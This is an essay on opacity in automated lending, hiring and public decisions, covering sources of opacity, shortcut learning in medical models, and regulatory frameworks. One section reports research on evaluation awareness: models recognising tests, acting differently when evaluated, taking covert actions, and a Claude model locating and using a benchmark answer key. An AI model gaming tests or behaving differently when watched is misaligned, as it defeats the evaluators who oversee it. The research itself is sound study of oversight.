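# Opacity of AI decisions as a risk, and the duty to explain them in hiring, credit and public decisions

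## What opacity is, and what counting it as a risk would mean

Opacity, in writing about automated decisions, means that a given person cannot know or understand how a system reaches its results. The term became common with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such programs to estimate who will repay a loan, employers to sort job applications, and insurers and public bodies to decide who receives care or benefits. The people affected are often told little beyond the result. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have responded by imposing duties to give reasons. Whether those duties address the right problem depends on what, if anything, is wrong with opacity.

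### Two decisions

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whom to refuse a loan. The bank has records of past borrowers' income, employment, existing debt and credit history, and of whether they repaid. A learning algorithm fits the model to these records by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its estimates match what past borrowers did as closely as possible. For each new application, the model estimates the probability of default, from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) work through a case of this kind, in which the applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted twice. If the model outputs 0.8 and the threshold is 0.6, the bank refuses the loan. The model supplied only the 0.8; people at the bank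 chose the threshold and could explain why.

The second case is a job applicant whose CV is one of 400 that an employer has received for a post. The employer uses a large language model to score them. This is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple arithmetic operations, that a developer trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The employer's software sends the model the job description, one CV and an instruction to rate the candidate out of 100. The model converts this text into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers and produces a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks from the likely ones, and the resulting digits are the score. It repeats this for each CV and ranks the applicants by score. The applicant comes 310th, and no recruiter opens their CV.

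The bank's 0.8 estimates a defined event, so the bank can check it against later repayments. A 62 out of 100 from a general-purpose language model estimates nothing in particular unless the employer has compared such scores with how people later did in the job. A credit model also has a list of named variables, while the language model's inputs include every phrase in the CV and the wording of the employer's instruction. Even in older recruitment systems, features act in combination. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a system that uses work experience, grades, age, gender and other factors, which can combine to produce a result that nobody can trace to particular ones.

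### Where the opacity comes from

Many later writers start from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, which distinguishes three sources of opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of the specialist skill needed to read code, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

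Even a simple system can be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the owner gave access, but trade-secret protection prevents this. A bank may withhold its scoring formula for the same reason, or because it fears that applicants will game it. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, argues that this fear is justified only where applicants can easily change how they score on a criterion without becoming better risks. Someone who pays bills on time for three years to improve a credit score, for example, has also become a better borrower.

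Now suppose the bank publishes everything, and the model turns out to be one that Tajouri and colleagues give as an example of a readable design:

score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.3 × credit history − 0.2 × income

Some opacity comes from a lack of technical knowledge, and more disclosure does not remove it. Many applicants, and perhaps the lawyer or official they complain to, cannot tell what raises or lowers the score, even when a statistician can see it at once.

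Complexity can make a system opaque even to a statistician. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that the developers of a neural network choose its architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but not the final values of its parameters, which interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow an input through to an output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that even an expert who can understand any single part may be unable to work through so many connections. Some authors, including Peters, call the strongest form of this opacity "in-principle". The term can mislead, because every operation in the network is computable and open to inspection. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, on whose analysis Zednik builds, used "impossible to know" to mean impossible for an agent with limited time, money and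 computing power. Better tools can therefore reduce this opacity, though perhaps not eliminate it.

The three sources of opacity call for different remedies. Cofone proposes challenging the stated grounds for secrecy, providing an expert interpreter for people without the training, and, for complexity, disclosing what can still be disclosed, such as what data went in and how often the system errs. The CV ranking can be opaque for all three reasons at once, and then removing one achieves little. If the developer published the language model's billions of parameters, the applicant in 310th place would understand the ranking no better than before.

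*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers another classification. It distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the processing method, and adds "deep" opacity, which concerns the information in the data and how that information holds up against new methods or additional data. For example, a bank record that reveals little today may reveal more once someone combines it with another.

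Burrell's list also omits the opacity that arises when a model changes over time. Models lose accuracy as conditions change from those in their training data, so their owners retrain them, and retraining can change results in ways nobody intended. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity: experts who inspect the system cannot say why its current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Hatherley's example is a diagnostic system, but the same problem can arise in lending. Suppose two people with identical finances apply to the same bank, one in March and one in June, and the bank retrains its model in May. It lends to the first and refuses the second. Even an accurate account of how the June model works would not explain the difference, because it would cover only the June model. The newer version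 is not necessarily better in a particular case, either. Hatherley cites findings that adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy, and that changing only the order of the data can produce a substantially different model. An employer who rents a language model is even more exposed to update opacity, because the vendor controls when the model changes.

### Opaque to whom

Humphreys defined a system as opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik interprets these as the steps or states that the agent could cite to explain the result. Opacity is therefore always relative to an agent, and the same system can be opaque to one person but not to another.

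In the loan example, the developer can look up every parameter but may still be unable to explain the decision, since neural networks often encode abstract properties that do not correspond to any single parameter. The bank that deploys the model sees the inputs, the scores and, in time, the repayments, but if it bought the model from a vendor, it may see nothing of the model's inner workings. The applicant sees only the refusal. A regulator needs to know whether the system complies with laws on discrimination and data protection, and may have to demand the records needed to find out.

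Cofone describes a case in which this unevenness mattered. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a Senate investigation, the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is not an estimate of the overall error rate. The company had these figures all along, but patients did not. Anyone who saw the figures could have recognized the need for an investigation without understanding how the tool worked.

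### Interpretability, explanation and justification

Researchers use the vocabulary of this field loosely, and some treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. Three ideas are worth keeping apart.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. It depends on both the model and the person, and it exists before the model is used on any applicant. The three-term formula above is highly interpretable to a statistician, while a large neural network is barely interpretable to anyone.

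An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a decision came out as it did. An example is "We refused your loan mainly because you have defaulted twice recently and earn 900 euros a month." This is true only if the defaults and the income were the main reasons for the 0.8. A bank can offer an explanation even when its model is not interpretable, by using techniques that estimate which inputs mattered, but it is then harder to check whether the explanation is true.

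A justification is an account of why a decision was right. In one of the dialogues Tajouri and colleagues constructed, a lender tells a refused applicant that their debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45 per cent, that credit policy forbids loans above that level, and that the rule exists to keep borrowers out of unmanageable debt. This justification could be sound even if the model reached its score in some other way.

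A decision can be explained without being justified. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) imagines a perfectly transparent procedure that ranks transplant patients by proper medical criteria, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Everyone can see why such a driver fell in the queue, which gives them a reason to distrust the procedure. A decision can also be justified without an explanation of what caused it. The paper notes that an appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge wrote down and does not normally ask what really moved the judge. In discussing credit, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) similarly observes that nobody expects a record of the neurons that fired while a judge was deciding, yet technical explanations of AI often offer something of that sort.

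Researchers disagree about how explanation and justification relate. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, while Babic and colleagues think a decision can be justified without any explanation of how the model reached it. For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification aims to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. But people can accept bad reasons and reject good ones, so an applicant's satisfaction with an account does not show that it is correct.

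### Three meanings of "a risk in itself"

Someone who calls opacity a risk in itself may mean that it wrongs or harms people even when the outcome is right. Suppose a loan applicant really would have defaulted, the model is accurate and treats groups alike, and a full review would confirm the refusal. On this view, the applicant is still wronged or harmed if she cannot find out why she was refused. "Risk" is then an odd word, because the harm occurs every time. Error rates cannot settle whether the view is right. Its defenders need a moral argument that opacity directly damages a specific interest of the applicant's. If the damage is that she plans badly because she lacks information, they are objecting to a later bad outcome. They must also account for human decision-makers. Peters discusses an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, were handed the other photograph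 by sleight of hand, and in most cases sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. If loan officers are no better at knowing their own grounds, anyone who objects to opaque models must object to the officers too or find a relevant difference. Peters thinks there is one, because people who give reasons tend to hold themselves to those reasons afterwards. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) rejects the moral claim, holding that opacity is not inherently unethical and transparency is not inherently virtuous.

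A different claim is that opacity is a separate cause of harm because it makes other harms more likely or harder to detect. A bank's file may list a default that belongs to someone else with the same name, and an applicant who never learns that defaults counted has no reason to check. Zednik writes that opacity prevents regulators from determining whether a system processes data fairly. These mechanisms are plausible, but testing the causal claim requires comparing similar systems that start out equally accurate, some of which are opaque to the people who could correct them and some of which are not. If the claim is true, errors should last longer or reach more people in the opaque systems. Researchers would also have to specify the source of the opacity. In the nH Predict case, the company withheld performance figures, so the case bears on secrecy and provides little evidence about whether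 a complicated model is dangerous when its owner publishes its results.

The third possibility is that opacity is only a marker. Opaque systems may tend to be newer, more complex, or run by firms with something to hide, and so may go wrong more often without the opacity contributing anything. It would then make sense to measure errors and group differences directly. Unlike the moral claim, this view competes with the causal claim. If it is right, then once a system's measured results are known, learning that the system is opaque does not change the probability of harm. To show that, its defenders would need evidence that tests catch the harms that matter, including harms to small groups and to people with unusual files, and that test results carry over to use. Neither is guaranteed. Hatherley observes that a system can be reliable across a whole population but unreliable in one locality or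 for one group of patients. Rost notes that some recent frontier models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. And after an update, the published test results are for a model that the bank no longer uses.

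## The argument that opacity is a risk in itself

If test results always held up in use, a bank would have no safety reason to care how its model works. The main argument for counting opacity as a risk begins with the ways in which they fail to hold up. It goes as follows:

1. Tests cover only some of the conditions that a system will meet in use.
2. A good test record supports trust in a new case only to the extent that the case resembles the tested ones in the respects that affect the system's output.
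3. Someone who knows the system's mechanism can tell which respects those are, and so where the resemblance fails.
4. Therefore, of two systems with equal test scores, the one that nobody can inspect can carry the greater risk.

This is a version of the causal claim, so its defenders need not hold that opacity wrongs an applicant whom the bank rightly refuses.

### What a test record covers

Suppose the bank checks its model against 10,000 past loans, chosen at random, and finds that it misjudged 5 per cent of them. The bank can calculate a margin of error for that figure without understanding the model. If future borrowers come from the same population, the true error rate is very probably within about 0.4 percentage points of 5 per cent. A critic can add that every test is incomplete. Engineers do not load a bridge with every possible combination of lorries, and no bank tests a loan officer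 on every kind of applicant. Incomplete testing then seems unavoidable, and not a particular objection to opaque models.

But the margin holds only for the average, and only for the population that the bank sampled. If 200 of the 10,000 borrowers were self-employed, the margin for them is about 3 points. The population and the format of its data can also change. Hatherley gives examples from medicine: a hospital replaces its record-keeping software and the same facts arrive in a different format, wealthier residents move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts more people to see a doctor. A bank faces the same problem when it buys another lender's customers or when interest rates jump. It also has no repayment records for the people it refused, so the test leaves them out. The critic is right that a transparent model has these problems too, so opacity matters only if it makes them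 harder to find.

Some philosophers defend computational reliabilism, a theory Hatherley discusses, under which a user is justified in accepting a reliable system's output whether or not the user understands the system. A doctor could then defer to a diagnostic model with a better record than her own. But error rates differ between the whole population and particular places or groups, and Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one of these measures. To choose the right one for a particular patient, the doctor would have to know which of the patient's features affect the output. Besides test scores, defenders of the theory accept the system's design and its use of established scientific theory as evidence of reliability. This evidence is knowledge of how the system works, although the developer can hold it on the user's behalf.

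Still, new cases can resemble tested ones more or less closely, and varied testing can partly substitute for understanding how a model works. A model that has predicted repayment well in twenty regions, through a boom and a recession, will probably do so in another region. An equally long record from one region in good times is much weaker evidence that the model will work elsewhere.

### What inspection has found

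The best-known case for examining how a model reaches its predictions comes from American research in the 1990s on which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by the computer scientist Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, and colleagues, describes how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, and guessing gives 0.5. Another model, made of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked.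 A hospital that relied on the prediction to send such patients home would have removed the care that made them low-risk.

Further records from the same hospitals could not have exposed the fault, since asthma patients died less often in those records too. The rule improved the test score but would have made the model more dangerous in use. The researchers set the neural network aside because they feared it had learned the same pattern, and others that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients and 46 variables to train a model that shows the effect of each variable as a graph. The asthma effect appeared again, but this time an expert could see and remove it. The readable model reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

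The case is weaker evidence for inspection than it first appears, because the researchers did not look inside the neural network. They found the rule in a different model and inferred that the network probably contained something similar. They could also have compared the network's predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. Someone could run that check on all 46 variables, but would still need medical knowledge to recognize that the result for asthma was misleading.

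Hospital markings on chest X-rays produced a similar fault. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. A network trained on images from two of the systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two, but only 0.815 on images from the third. About 34 per cent of the images from one of the training hospitals showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other, so the source of an image was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. A separate network could identify the hospital more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Heat maps showed that this network relied on the corners of the image, where technicians place metal tokens to mark left and right.

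Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because test images usually come from the same sources as the training images, so the cue keeps working and the score stays high. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists further examples, including models that took a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, the condition it treats. In the pneumonia study, however, a test at another hospital was enough to reveal the drop in performance, and looking at image regions helped to explain it afterwards.

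*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026) makes a bolder claim for the value of inspecting models. The study examined an image model with 144 attention heads, components that determine which parts of an image the model draws on. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice the weight of the central lung area. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those images and hardly changed in the others. When they switched off the same head in a related model that diagnoses chest conditions, the diagnosis changed in 4.9 per cent of the images with the corner pattern and 5.2 per cent of the rest. With three such heads off, the figures were 9.8 and 11.7 per cent.

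Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model spreads the shortcut over many components, so inspection finds what behavioural testing cannot. But their figures could also mean that the attention head responds to corner text while the diagnosis hardly depends on it. Painting over the text changed the head's attention, but no experiment showed that it made a diagnosis worse. A hospital that rejected the model on this evidence might be rejecting a harmless one.

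Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of a shortcut in *Mask of Truth*. They took 93,203 chest X-rays and made versions with the lungs blacked out and versions with everything else blacked out. For all five conditions studied, networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Networks trained and tested on images with a whole box around the lungs removed still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the image. Some of this performance may be legitimate, since fluid around the lungs, for example, can show beyond the edge of the mask. But a network that does worse when only the lungs are visible is clearly using information from elsewhere in the image.

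*Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* describes another test of this kind, for models that detect cancer. Researchers train one model without any data from a particular hospital, and another with data from that hospital for only some of the diagnoses. The extra data should make the second model more accurate on new patients from the hospital. If it makes the model less accurate, the model has probably learned to recognize the hospital's images instead of the disease.

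Results like these are the best objection to the premise about mechanisms, because they show that well-designed tests can often find where the resemblance fails. Sourget and colleagues only had to know where the lungs are, which counts against the usual reply that a tester must already suspect a particular shortcut. Tests of decisions about people can rarely rely on such knowledge. Nobody can mark off the part of a loan file that bears on repayment as one can outline a lung, and the text of a CV can be changed in an unlimited number of ways. Inspection has the most to add in these cases, if it works.

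### From ignorance to risk

Even if inspection reveals faults that tests miss, it does not immediately follow that opacity is a risk in itself. Two models with equal test scores may fail equally often on untested cases and differ only in what people know about them. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, states that being unable to measure a system's risks does not imply that they are high or low.

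The reply is that knowledge changes what the bank can do. In an invented example, the bank has a readable model and an opaque one, each with an error rate of 5 per cent for employed borrowers. One applicant in ten is self-employed, and neither model has been tested on them. Each model's error rate for the self-employed is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 45 per cent. A loan officer would misjudge 15 per cent of self-employed applicants.

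- If the bank uses either model for everyone, it can expect to misjudge 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 per cent of applicants.
- With the opaque model, it does better to send every self-employed applicant to the loan officer: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 per cent.
- With the readable model, it can find out in advance whether the model works for the self-employed, and call on the officer only if it does not: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (½ × 5 + ½ × 15) = 5.5 per cent.

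Opacity raises this bank's error rate by half a percentage point, and the increase grows with the share of applicants whom no test has covered. It disappears if nobody inspects the readable model, or if the bank tests the opaque one on self-employed borrowers. The argument also assumes that the two models have equal scores. If the opaque model misjudged 4 per cent of employed borrowers instead of 5, its overall error rate would be 5.1 per cent, and it would be the safer choice. The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer the model one can inspect, but a modest gain in accuracy can outweigh it.

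### Systems that can tell a test from real use

In all of these cases, the gap between test and use is an accident of the data. A large language model can also create a gap by behaving differently when it is being tested. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the broadest version of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that many of the dangers of generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and that people who understood the models could deal with those dangers far more easily. Because the mechanisms emerge in training, nobody can reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Deception is especially hard to rule out because a deceptive system would behave well under questioning, which Amodei compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

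"Consequences" is too strong a word. If a model has a tendency to deceive, training produced it, and opacity only kept people from finding it in time. The essay's account of the evidence fits this weaker claim. Amodei wrote that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he blamed opacity for that too, since researchers could not catch a model doing either. But the evidence would also be missing if the tendency were rare or absent. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability, which it hopes will win customers in industries that need to explain their decisions. He names mortgage lending as a field where the law already blocks opaque models, but whether it does depends on what lenders must tell the people they refuse.

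Since then, researchers have measured how well language models' outputs or internal states distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use, all of them conversations or coding sessions. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than its predecessors. The experiment measured what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they do unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models it covered.

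*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) brings together findings from developers. Anthropic found internal signs that a model suspected it was being tested on about 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, against fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations. In a separate alignment evaluation, a Claude model stated this suspicion in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts. The 26 and 9 per cent figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to think that a model's words reveal only part of what an internal examination would.

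A model that recognises a test undermines it only if it behaves differently as a result, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that a model took covert actions more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred that it was taking a web-research benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The size of the problem seems to depend on the model and the behaviour.

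If a model behaves differently when tested, a reassuring result can be badly wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, under a safety limit of 10 per cent. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent. They also prove that averaging across trials cannot reveal such a difference. If half the trials look like tests and half look like real use, a model that behaves safely only in the test-like trials scores 50 per cent, the same as a model that behaves safely half the time in both.

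The obvious remedy is to report the two conditions separately. This does not require anyone to look inside the model, but it does require trials that the model cannot distinguish from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why such trials may be unavailable for some dangers. If nobody yet uses models for a certain high-stakes task, a model given that task can tell that it is being tested. Examining the model's internals is then one of the few remaining ways to check, and its value depends on how well people can interpret them.

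This weakens outcome testing much more for some decisions than for others. A credit model with a fixed list of variables gets the same kind of input in a test as in a real application. But an invented CV with a fictitious employer might look like a test to a language model that scores CVs. The studies above concern coding, research and safety tests, so they don't show whether this happens in recruitment. An employer can reduce the danger by testing with real applications, changing a name or an age and comparing the scores.

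### How official frameworks classify opacity

NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, and its framework treats opacity as something that makes risk harder to measure. Another chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), seems to go further by calling accurate but opaque systems "undesirable", in the same sentence as secure but unfair ones. But its reason is still about detection, since it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, especially as the system changes. NIST accepts that a transparent system may also have none of these qualities, and it names no wrong that opacity itself does to a person, so it adopts the causal reading. The agency is revising the framework.

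The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier classifications, gives lack of transparency or interpretability a separate category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists it alongside lack of robustness and dangerous capabilities. The category's definition consists of effects, namely mistrust, difficulty in enforcing standards or holding anyone accountable, and errors that nobody can identify or correct. This too is the causal reading, in which opacity is bad because of its results, even though the category is separate. A risk's appearance in many earlier lists shows that people worry about it, but not how large it is.

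Bank supervisors treat opacity as part of "model risk", the danger of losses from decisions based on a model's output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, states that a lack of explainability "amplifies" this risk. For instance, an insurer may underprice its policies without noticing, or biases against customers may go undetected. Because it treats opacity as a cause of other harms, the paper would let banks use a complex model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if it performs significantly better than simpler ones, subject to frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to stop it quickly. Better performance would not make up for opacity so easily if opacity wronged the customer whatever the outcome.

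Some national rules in their survey are stricter. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to treat a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. A similar rule would exclude many models elsewhere. In a 2024 British survey, half of the financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use.

American supervisors have moved towards treating opacity as a marker of risk rather than a risk in itself. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance with new guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It attributes a model's inherent risk to its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Opacity is not on the list, and complexity raises the risk whether or not anyone understands the model. Interpretability measures are one option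 for checking a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate, while comparing outputs with real outcomes is a main component of validation. An accompanying bulletin to banks from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a handbook that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, had told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating their models' risk.

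The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that estimates the probability of default, but not a language model that reads the same loan application. The Federal Reserve leaves the choice of controls for the excluded systems to each bank's risk management, and in April the agencies said they planned to request information on how banks use these systems.

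## The argument for judging AI decisions by outcomes

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for about half a century, and nobody is sure why it works. The philosopher Alex John London drew on such cases in 2019 to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Doctors had evidence that patients got better, and London thinks the same kind of evidence should decide whether a hospital uses a model. Babic and colleagues extend this reasoning beyond medicine. They hold that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it, including in hiring and lending.

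### Trust without understanding

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where an engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because the theory of loads and materials is nearly complete. Medical theory is patchy, and relying on it has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took large doses developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. London argues that if doctors choose a simpler model over a more accurate one, missed diagnoses will harm patients. He wants more evidence than a test score before a model is trusted. Regulators would limit each model to a specific task, and developers would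 have to test it on varied data, compare it with existing care in a trial and keep checking it in use.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this position with computational reliabilism, the theory that Hatherley discusses. On this theory, an output can be trusted if a reliable process produced it. Suppose two models have each classified 95 of 100 past loans correctly, one by a dependable method and the other by luck. The dependable one is more likely to do as well on the next 100. People can gather evidence of a model's reliability without following its computation, by comparing its outputs with known answers, checking that results do not depend on an arbitrary modelling choice, looking at how similar systems have performed, and asking experts.

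Durán and Jongsma claim only that a model's reliability justifies believing its output, not acting on it. When a reliable model detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another, given the same output, waits for symptoms because of the side effects. Similarly, a bank could not determine from a perfectly reliable default estimate of 0.8 whether 0.6 is the right threshold for refusing a loan.

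In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so people cannot say which technical features would provide it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that treating it as the goal hides other ways to achieve those aims. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, notes that Krishnan does not consider this a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

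These positions share three premises:

1. People can establish that a system is reliable without knowing how it works.
2. Looking inside a system adds little to careful testing, and can mislead.
3. Whatever people want from transparency, they can check in the results or secure by other means.

### How well the premises hold

Medicine supports the premise about reliability, but through an unusually strong method, the randomised trial. Chance decides who receives the drug, so the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated patients without it. A bank that checks its model against past loans has no such comparison group. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) add in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way every year, while many models change as they receive new data.

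Errors that follow a change in conditions can also be hard to see. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a model learns that patients from one postcode, near a toxic factory, tend to have serious cancers, and it uses the postcode to judge unclear scans. Five years later the factory has closed, and the model overestimates how serious these patients' cancers are, so some have operations they do not need. Their doctors are unlikely to notice, because a patient who recovers from a needless operation looks like one whom the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can reveal such errors.

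The premise that looking inside a model adds little is weaker. London rejects the usual lesson of the asthma case, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. London argues that the model correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals then gave, which was all the records could show. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who could safely go home. In London's view, the hospital had to restrict the model to its tested use but did not need a readable one. But someone still had to notice that the two questions differed, and the researchers noticed because one of their models had readable rules. A trial of sending low-risk patients home might also have revealed the fault, but only after putting some asthma patients in danger.

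Someone who inspects a credit model wants to know how the model uses a loan file, and can be right about that without a theory of why people default. The failed theories of cancer treatment were about a disease, so their failure does not show that inspecting a model is useless.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that inspection leads to a regress. To make a complex model understandable, an analyst runs a second program that displays what drove the output, perhaps as a heat map. But the analyst needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect as the first. This is a good objection to trusting a heat map because it looks convincing. It doesn't apply to a bank that lends by a short formula, which needs no second program. The objection is also awkward for a reliabilist, because if a credit model's record can justify trusting it, so can an explanation program's record,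 for example of correctly predicting which changes to an application will alter the model's decision.

Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability, and in one passage call it necessary, which Véliz and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* (2021) presents reliabilism as an alternative to transparency, but says that the list of indicators is open and that trust comes in degrees. If so, inspecting a system can count as evidence alongside testing it, and the disagreement is over how much inspection adds.

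Judging a model by its results may not serve every purpose of transparency. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote names two purposes that opacity can undermine in medicine: making sure that a model works beyond its training data, and combining a clinician's judgement with the model's. Testing the model in new places addresses the first, but the second is harder. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.8, and knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, cannot tell whether the score already reflects this. The bank can measure whether officers do better on average with the model than without it, but this officer cannot use that average to decide when to overrule the model.

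Opacity also seems more acceptable when a person is involved in the decision. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The CV ranking is closer to the autonomous kind, because no recruiter opens the CV of the applicant ranked 310th.

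### Human deciders are opaque too

Replacing an AI model with a loan officer would not remove opacity. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that regulators risk holding machines to a standard that people do not meet. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Human judges could not meet that standard, because their written reasons may conceal motives they are barely aware of. Research also suggests that prejudicial press coverage affects judges much as it affects jurors, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth.

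People can offer a short account of their beliefs, their aims and the few factors that weighed most in a decision. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the design stance, which explains a thing by how its parts work together. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation for automated decisions, but want explanations of the intentional kind, such as a list of the factors that counted for and against an applicant. They would make the standard of explanation depend on what is at stake, for people and machines alike.

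People may also overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the work of researchers who concluded that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people could be bad for society. The magazine replies that a lot depends on whether the algorithms are more accurate, which has to be shown for hiring, healthcare and punishment.

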